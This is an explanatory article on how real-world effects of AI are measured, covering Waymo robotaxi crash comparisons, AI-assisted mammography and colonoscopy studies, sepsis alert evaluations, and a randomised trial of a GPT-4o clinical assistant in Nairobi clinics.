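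People may also treat Waymo differently from a private driver. Two private drivers might settle a dent in cash without telling an insurer, but this is less likely when one of the cars belongs to a large company. However, Waymo's sensor recordings of each crash may discourage weak claims. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Waymo had a large part in this study. It supplied the claims and mileage data for its fleet, and Swiss Re supplied the human baseline. Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on Waymo's 2024 comparison of its crashes with human benchmarks.

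### Reading every crash report

IIHS had no such partnership, though it needed Waymo's published mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies sent NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents involving driverless or supervised vehicles from several companies. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that happened with the automation disengaged, or that weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. They also dropped two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

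The researchers removed Waymo's minor crashes instead of raising the human count. They read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They kept 159 crashes, counting every "maybe" as a yes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

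For human drivers, they took police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration, leaving out freeways.

| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
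| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities changes the result only slightly, to 67%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

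Waymo had too few crashes in Austin to show whether it crashes more or less often than human drivers. It had 2, and would have had 1.9 at the human rate. That is consistent with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, where it reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark.

San Francisco shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the remaining factor of 3.6, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's taxis stayed mostly in the dense city. If so, the 35% understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

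### How much depends on judgement

The 68% figure depends heavily on which crashes the researchers kept. Their sample contained 372 driverless Waymo crashes. Counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 they were sure a person would have reported gives 0.5, 88% below the human rate. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if they had been wrong to leave out 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded. That seems unlikely, because many of those crashes were very minor.

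A smaller error is quite possible. Teoh and colleagues checked their method by looking at how often the crash reports mentioned police involvement. The share was 16% for crashes judged not reportable, 42% for those judged possibly reportable and 68% for those judged reportable. The researchers conclude that their method probably overcounts Waymo's crashes. But those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they kept, so the check doesn't clearly support that conclusion. However, police can be involved without filing a report, and they may pay unusual attention to a driverless car.

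In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) repeated the exercise with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a written set of rules. The model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count were higher by the same proportion, its crash rate would be 61% below the human rate.

Jang also found a possible problem for human readers in the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model, which saw only the description, agreed in just 7. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text to decide who struck whom and who was mainly responsible.

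### Empty cars, slow streets and dry weather

Thirty-one of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so it lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Twenty-five of the 31 crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with passengers aboard. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as the others, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74%. The 68% figure is less affected because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

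Waymo's crash rate also depends on whether miles driven without passengers are counted. Cars without passengers had 48% of Waymo's crashes. If they also drove 48% of its miles, Waymo would have had about 2.5 crashes, including those of empty cars, for every million miles driven with a passenger. That is only 39% below the human rate. Human taxis drive without passengers too, so this isn't a fair comparison either. But a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce its total crashes needs to know how much driving they add, and Waymo doesn't publish separate mileage figures for cars with and without passengers.

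The roads differ as well. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24%). Slow streets probably make injuries less likely, but busy ones produce more minor collisions. Without data on the miles driven at each speed limit, nobody can work out the net effect.

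Weather probably has little effect on the comparison in these cities. Waymo notes that they get little snow, and 3% of its crashes happened on wet roads, against 5% of the human ones. However, the results can't show how the cars would perform in a northern winter. Darkness may bias the comparison against Waymo, because 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving late at night than people do, when human crash rates are higher, the human benchmark is too low.

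The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it appropriate for measuring Waymo's effect on today's traffic, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

### Why two kinds of records are better than one

The Swiss Re and IIHS studies could both be wrong, but mostly for different reasons, so explaining away both results would require two large, unrelated errors that happened to favour Waymo. Bad estimates of annual mileage among insured drivers could distort Swiss Re's claims study but not the IIHS study, which took its human mileage from the government. The IIHS study could have misjudged crash descriptions, which Swiss Re did not use.

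Liability claims mostly reflect crashes for which the driver is to blame, which probably explains why Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims but only 68% fewer crashes overall. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. Most crashes involve two vehicles, so human drivers are presumably the main contributor in about half of theirs, or 2 per million miles. Waymo's rate would then be about 90% lower, close to the Swiss Re result of 88%.

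The studies share some weaknesses. Both compare Waymo with average drivers and rely on the company's unverified mileage data. Waymo would have to be reporting more than three times its true mileage for that alone to explain the 68% figure, which is hard to believe.

Jang uses quasi-induced exposure, a check that doesn't require mileage data. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For driverless cars from all operators, it was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23) in crashes that involved a tow, an airbag deployment or at least a suspected minor injury. As with emergency braking, the ratio would be too low if the cars' sudden stops caused other drivers to hit them more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven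 ones (interval 65% less often to 3% more often).

### What insurers still lack

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can rate automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). NAMIC also points out that no clear legal framework settles who owns or can use the data from an automated vehicle. Another trade association, APCIA (2026), wants insurers to be able to identify which driving systems and software a vehicle carries.

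This position is compatible with the safety findings. A premium depends on both the number of claims and their average cost, and the Mazda data showed that claims can become less frequent but more expensive. Eleven claims, including two unresolved injury claims, are far too few to estimate an average cost.

They also come from a single company, Waymo, which is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a person might have reported, but they couldn't calculate a rate without its mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A company whose cars crash often has little reason to publish its mileage, so the operators with known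 crash rates may well be safer than the rest.

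## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Researchers can compare observational and randomised estimates of AI's effect in breast screening, unlike in driver assistance. A German study estimated its effect from radiologists' ordinary work, while a Swedish trial assigned AI at random over roughly the same period.

Both countries regularly invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests. Screening can miss a cancer, but it can also harm a woman by leading to tests or treatment she never needed.

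### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how 119 radiologists used software from Vara, a company that employs some of the authors. The software tagged 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and rated about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear, an alert showed where to look again.

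Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their ordinary software. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report through the AI viewer. That put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

The women had no part in choosing the viewer, so differences between cautious and careless patients are not a concern. However, radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing. This was a problem because some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because suspicious cases were easier to discuss when everyone had marked the images in the same program, and because for part of the study the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once.

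As a result, the control group received more of the images likely to show cancer. This confounding by indication makes AI look worse at finding cancer, because the AI group had fewer cancers to find. The researchers learned of the habit by talking to radiologists during the study and had to replace their planned analysis.

### Adjusting for the choice

Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of 8%. Splitting the examinations by tag changes the comparison:

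| | Tagged normal | Cancers among them | Not tagged normal | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 105,848 | 1,659 |
| Control group | 107,164 | 25 | 93,915 | 1,177 |

Nearly all the cancers were in untagged examinations, where radiologists found 15.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. Standardising both groups to the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations, as with highway and city miles, gives 6.9 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.6 in the control group, which raises the difference from 8% to 23%.

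That still ignores differences between radiologists, since those who liked the AI viewer may have been unusually good or bad at finding cancer. Eisemann and colleagues therefore calculated a propensity score for each examination, based on its tag and on which radiologists had read it. Some groups of radiologists almost always used AI and others almost never did, which left few fair comparisons among them. The researchers dealt with this by overlap weighting:

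weight of an AI examination = 1 − propensity score

weight of a control examination = propensity score

An examination read with AI gets a weight of 0.05 if its propensity score is 0.95, and a weight of 0.5 if its score is 0.5. The result therefore mostly reflects radiologists who read some examinations with AI and some without.

After weighting, the detection rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a reduction of 2.5% (95% confidence interval from a 6.5% reduction to a 1.7% increase). The recall result depends heavily on the weighting, because the raw recall rate was 16% higher with AI.

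### What the adjustment could have missed

The tag has only two values, but radiologists could also react to the image itself. A radiologist who opened an untagged examination in the AI viewer and saw a worrying patch could still switch programs before submitting the report. The raw counts suggest some remaining difference between the groups, but in the opposite direction, since the software rated 3.7% of the AI group's untagged examinations as highly suspicious, against 3.3% in the control group. That difference would exaggerate the benefit of AI unless adjusting for the radiologists, which also partly adjusts for their sites, removed it.

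Eisemann and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a placebo intervention that could not have had any effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, which they take to indicate that no confounding remained. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of 10% could have gone unnoticed.

The alerts provide a more convincing check, one that doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. In 204 cases, a radiologist who had judged an examination clear changed that judgment after an alert, and the woman turned out to have cancer. Without those cases, the AI group would have had 1,475 detected cancers instead of 1,679, so the alerts raised detection by up to 14%. The true figure may be lower because the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The calculation still suggests that a good part of the 17.6% difference is a real effect of the AI.

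### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial, radiologists did not choose when to use AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI after their mammograms had been taken. In the AI group, the software Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

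| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on AI | Radiologists | Random assignment |
| Radiologists | 119 | 16 |
| Readers with AI | Two | One for most women |
| Cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Change in detection | +18% (6 to 31) | +29% (9 to 51) |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |
| Change in recalls | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7) | +8% (−1 to +17) |

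Both studies found that AI increased detection, and chance could explain the difference between their estimates. This is encouraging for the observational method, but it's a weak test because, given both intervals, the effect in MASAI could be anywhere from 10% smaller to 33% larger than in PRAIM, measured as a ratio of the two detection ratios. Even PRAIM's unadjusted estimate of 8% falls only just outside MASAI's interval. The agreement looked closer at MASAI's interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, for which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a ratio of 1.2.

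More fundamentally, there was no particular reason to expect the two effects to be equal. PRAIM added AI to two human readers, while MASAI used one reader instead of two for most women, which cut the number of readings by 44%. The software also differed, MASAI included women aged 40 to 74, and the Swedish radiologists recalled women about half as often even without AI. A bias in PRAIM could therefore have offset a real difference between the two programmes. A proper calibration would estimate the effect in both an observational study and a randomised trial, using the same software, workflow and outcome.

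### Cancers found and harm prevented

The number of cancers detected is a surrogate outcome. Finding a tumour early helps a woman if it makes treatment more effective, but some tumours would never have caused symptoms. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or radiotherapy that does not help her. Nobody can tell from a mammogram, or usually from a biopsy, which tumours these are.

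Concern about overdiagnosis is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. In PRAIM, the most common type accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 7.8% more invasive cancers (interval 4.3% fewer to 21.3% more), but 29% fewer of the highest-grade invasive cancers (interval 1% to 48% fewer). It's hard to see why using AI would make radiologists miss the most aggressive tumours, so this may be due to chance or a remaining difference between the groups. MASAI's results are more reassuring, since 53 of its 76 extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer.

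A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly met the trial's aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more.

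Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that the reduction was not statistically significant, but interprets the extra cancers detected as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 420 screening and interval cancers with AI and 355 without. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the 65 extra diagnoses are presumably either tumours found earlier than they would have been or tumours that would never have caused symptoms. The trial's improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, can't separate these possibilities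 because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. The next screening rounds should help, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mostly brought diagnoses forward.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate is also a surrogate, but patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

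Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happens when doctors who are used to AI work without it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial in which the system switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

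The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

If AI caused this, it weakened the doctors' unaided work within months. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so any additional growths missed may have been mainly less dangerous ones. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, a drop that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at centres with high initial rates may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

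### Other explanations for the fall

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors may miss more growths. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

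A change in the patients seems the more serious problem. With screening suspended, the centres took more people from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but included more men, which should raise it. The adjustment used only two age groups, divided at 60, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. The change in patients would explain the whole fall in detection only if the later group had about a fifth fewer detectable adenomas than their age and sex predicted.

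The detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. Both rates fell, and AI kept a small advantage. We would expect this if the new patients had fewer adenomas, but also if the doctors had become less vigilant and AI made up for only part of it. A difference-in-differences comparison with Polish centres that had not introduced AI could have helped distinguish these explanations, since the suspension affected those centres too.

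Which procedures the doctors did without AI also matters. Automatic switching by date should have prevented them from saving AI for certain patients. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the paper doesn't make clear whether random assignment put every later patient in the unassisted group. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the tube. Without those data, nobody can tell whether the doctors looked less carefully or just for less time.

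Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task. An unnoticed adenoma is equally bad for the patient in either case, but a changed habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the original researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for better trials.

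### Later studies

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it robust evidence against loss of skill, but that seems too strong. Even after propensity-score matching, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team says that unmeasured confounding is the likely reason for the difference. If the patients examined without AI had more disease to find, that could have hidden a decline in the doctors' performance.

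The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the data are still compatible with a fall to about 23%. Inexperienced doctors did better while using AI, but their rate after its removal was not significantly different from their rate before AI.

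This makes a large, lasting loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor may be most likely to miss.

Beginners may respond differently from experienced doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six endoscopists. The evidence for a loss of skill among experienced doctors still comes mainly from one short before-and-after comparison with a serious confounder.

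### When AI changes the comparison group

Even an unproven loss of skill exposes a problem with comparing assisted and unassisted work after AI has arrived. The Polish detection rates give opposite answers depending on the comparison:

with AI − without AI, same period = 25.3% − 22.4% = +2.9 points

with AI − without AI, before its introduction = 25.3% − 28.4% = −3.1 points

If the patients were comparable and AI caused the fall in unassisted detection, introducing AI made care worse overall, even though doctors did better with it on than off. The +2.9 would correctly measure the effect of switching AI on for today's doctors, but not the effect of introducing it, which is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt it.

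Randomly assigning patients doesn't solve this when the same doctors treat both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit for this reason. Zhou cites a review of 44 such trials, in which the average detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If AI had lowered the unassisted rate by 6 points in all of them, that drop would account for three quarters of the 8-point gap. But Zhou points out that this depends on whether each trial's control-group doctors had been using AI.

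In both mammography studies, using AI could have changed how radiologists read images without it. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, and in PRAIM most radiologists contributed to both groups. If using AI made them less careful without it, both studies would overstate its benefit, so their agreement doesn't rule out this bias. They would understate the benefit if radiologists learned from the AI's marks. Neither study reports evidence of such a change, but neither was designed to look for one. A trial could detect it by randomly assigning whole screening centres to adopt AI or continue without it, and measuring the radiologists' unaided performance before and after.

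## Sepsis alerts and a language-model assistant for clinicians

The German radiologists chose when to open their AI viewer, whereas an alert in a hospital's record system appears automatically. The alert helps only if a clinician acts on it. Some researchers have evaluated this kind of advice by comparing patients whose clinicians responded to it with patients whose clinicians did not. Others have compared patients whose clinicians had the advice with patients whose clinicians lacked it.

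### Answered and unanswered alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that damages a person's organs. Prompt antibiotics can save the patient, but early signs such as a fast pulse or confusion have many other causes. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, searches hospital records for signs of sepsis and asks a clinician to confirm or reject the diagnosis. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 73% of the alerts within three hours and 89% eventually, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

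In 2022, Adams and colleagues published the best-known study of TREWS. The system had monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis who had triggered an alert. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for how ill they were. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14% for patients whose alert was confirmed in that time and 18% for the others.

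All of these patients had the alert, so the study compares quick confirmation with slow or no confirmation. A doctor who would have recognised the sepsis without the alert still counts as a quick responder.

Clinicians may also respond to an alert fastest when the sepsis is easy to recognise. Suppose an alert has no effect. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 have textbook symptoms and a 12% risk of death, while 400 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm 80% of the textbook cases within three hours and 40% of the confusing ones.

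| | Textbook cases | Confusing cases | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 | 160 | 89.6 | 14.0% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 120 | 240 | 62.4 | 17.3% |

The useless alert appears to lower mortality by 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the real study. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded severity, so a bias this large would have to come from something not in the records, such as how typical a patient looked at the bedside. Understaffing could also bias the result in this direction, since a ward too busy to answer alerts may be slow with everything else. But if clinicians responded faster to the patients who looked sickest, the estimated benefit of a quick response would be too small.

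Immortal time can distort this comparison too, because a patient who dies before anyone confirms the alert can never enter the confirmed group. The usual remedy is to start counting deaths three hours after the alert in both groups. The bias is probably small here. It would explain the whole difference only if about 22% of the deaths in the unconfirmed group occurred within three hours of the alert, which seems far too many.

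*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI advice in live use and rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias. The association may partly reflect a real benefit of treating sepsis early, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many deaths installing TREWS would prevent.

### Before and after the alert

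A before-and-after study avoids the problem of who answers the alerts, because it counts every eligible patient after the launch. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER, a system that alerts nurses, at two emergency departments in San Diego. The study included 6,217 adults with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023, and used a statistical model to predict what would have happened without the alerts. Deaths among patients with sepsis were 17% lower than predicted, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*.

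The result is close to the 18.7% for TREWS, but the two numbers measure different things. COMPOSER's estimates the effect of having the system, including the alerts that nurses ignored. Taj and colleagues therefore chose not to average the two figures.

The San Diego estimate depends on the model correctly predicting how deaths would have changed without the alert. The study began during a severe wave of Covid-19 and ended after the worst of the pandemic, so much else was changing. An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. If it leads doctors to diagnose 20 extra mild cases for every 100 they would have found without it, and none of those extra patients dies, the death rate among patients with sepsis falls by 17% even if the alert saves no lives. Counting deaths among all patients who came to the department would avoid this detection bias, but it would also dilute any real effect.

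A more recent evaluation, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), does count all inpatients, but its result is hard to believe. It studied a sepsis model from Epic, the American medical-records company, in one healthcare system. After the model became visible to clinicians in August 2024, 1.21% of inpatients died of any cause, a third fewer than the 1.82% predicted by a model trained on earlier patients. Long hospital stays were 30% less common than predicted, and antibiotic use was also lower.

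A sepsis alert is very unlikely to prevent a third of all hospital deaths, and the patient numbers suggest another explanation. The earlier period had 86,884 hospital encounters in 445 days, or 195 a day, while the later one had 14,254 in 128 days, or 111 a day. The alert can hardly have caused this 43% drop in admissions, so either the hospitals were admitting different patients or some records were missing. The later period also ended on 26 December, before the worst months of winter, whereas the earlier one included a whole winter.

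Hospitals without the tool can help show what would have happened anyway. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review of research related to nursing, describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after the introduction of a machine-learning tool. When the researchers subtracted the change in a control group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the tool had no effect.

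Randomized trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. The same review cites one trial that found fewer deaths and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. Taj and colleagues include a trial of 598 patients in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Across their nine studies, AI advice usually made care faster or more complete, but three of the four studies that reported fewer deaths were not randomized.

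### Patients just above and below a threshold

Many alerts appear when a patient's risk score crosses a fixed threshold, so researchers can use regression discontinuity to compare patients just above and just below it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this method to the Epic Deterioration Index and found that patients just above the threshold were less likely to have their care escalated. This is encouraging, but doctors decide when to escalate care, so an alert can change the escalation rate by changing their decisions, without changing how ill patients become.

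The largest such study concerns a simpler alert, based on a fixed rule instead of AI. Laboratories in Wales warn doctors when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, has risen by 50%. *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* (Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues) used records of 861,494 emergency hospital admissions from 2016 to 2021. Creatinine measurements vary slightly by chance, so patients with rises of 49% and 51% should be very similar. *From cutoff to causality* (Schaffer and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the threshold as mimicking randomisation.

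Some alerts had other triggers, so the cut-off was "fuzzy". Xie and colleagues therefore divided the jump in each outcome at the cut-off by the jump in the share of patients with an alert. The same calculation converts an effect of access into an effect of use.

About 30% of the hospital patients just below the threshold died within a year. The estimated effect of an alert was a 1.3 percentage point increase in deaths, with an interval from a 3.1-point decrease to a 4.7-point increase. The alerts made hospitals more likely to record the kidney injury, by 5.9 points from a base of 16%. In the one health board where the laboratory also telephoned the clinical team, recording rose by 12.7 points, but the alerts still had no detectable effect on deaths.

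Xie and colleagues checked the method on outcomes that the alerts could not plausibly affect, such as new cancers, and on years before the alerts existed. They found no effect in either, as expected. But their conclusion that alerts "exerted no effects on survival" is too strong, because the interval includes a fall in deaths of 3 points, almost as large as the difference in the TREWS study. The threshold study's result is consistent with two randomised trials that found no survival benefit. It weakens the evidence from earlier before-and-after studies, several of which had found fewer deaths after hospitals introduced kidney alerts.

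### AI Consult in Nairobi

A language model can comment on almost any part of a medical visit, so a comparison can't be based on a single score or disease. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, instead gave the tool to some of its clinicians and not to others.

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in the visit. It shows a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge the red pop-up but still makes every decision.

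*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to have AI Consult. Once the rollout began, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The paper calls this a quality improvement study, but its central comparison is randomised. That comparison measures the effect of access to the tool, because visits count towards the AI group whether or not the clinician followed the advice.

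To measure errors, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and showed the notes to 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya. The doctors didn't know the study involved AI. They rated the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much less often errors occurred in the AI group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column repeats the main-period analysis with another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, as the reviewer.

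| Type of error | First month | Main period | Main period, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) | 47% |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) | 19% |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) | 22% |

Korom and colleagues report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits with AI Consult. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of ordinary visits and 49% of visits with the tool. Most of these errors can't have done much harm that patients noticed. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, only 39% answered. Of those, 4.3% in the ordinary group and 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance.

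Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it doesn't account for the results.

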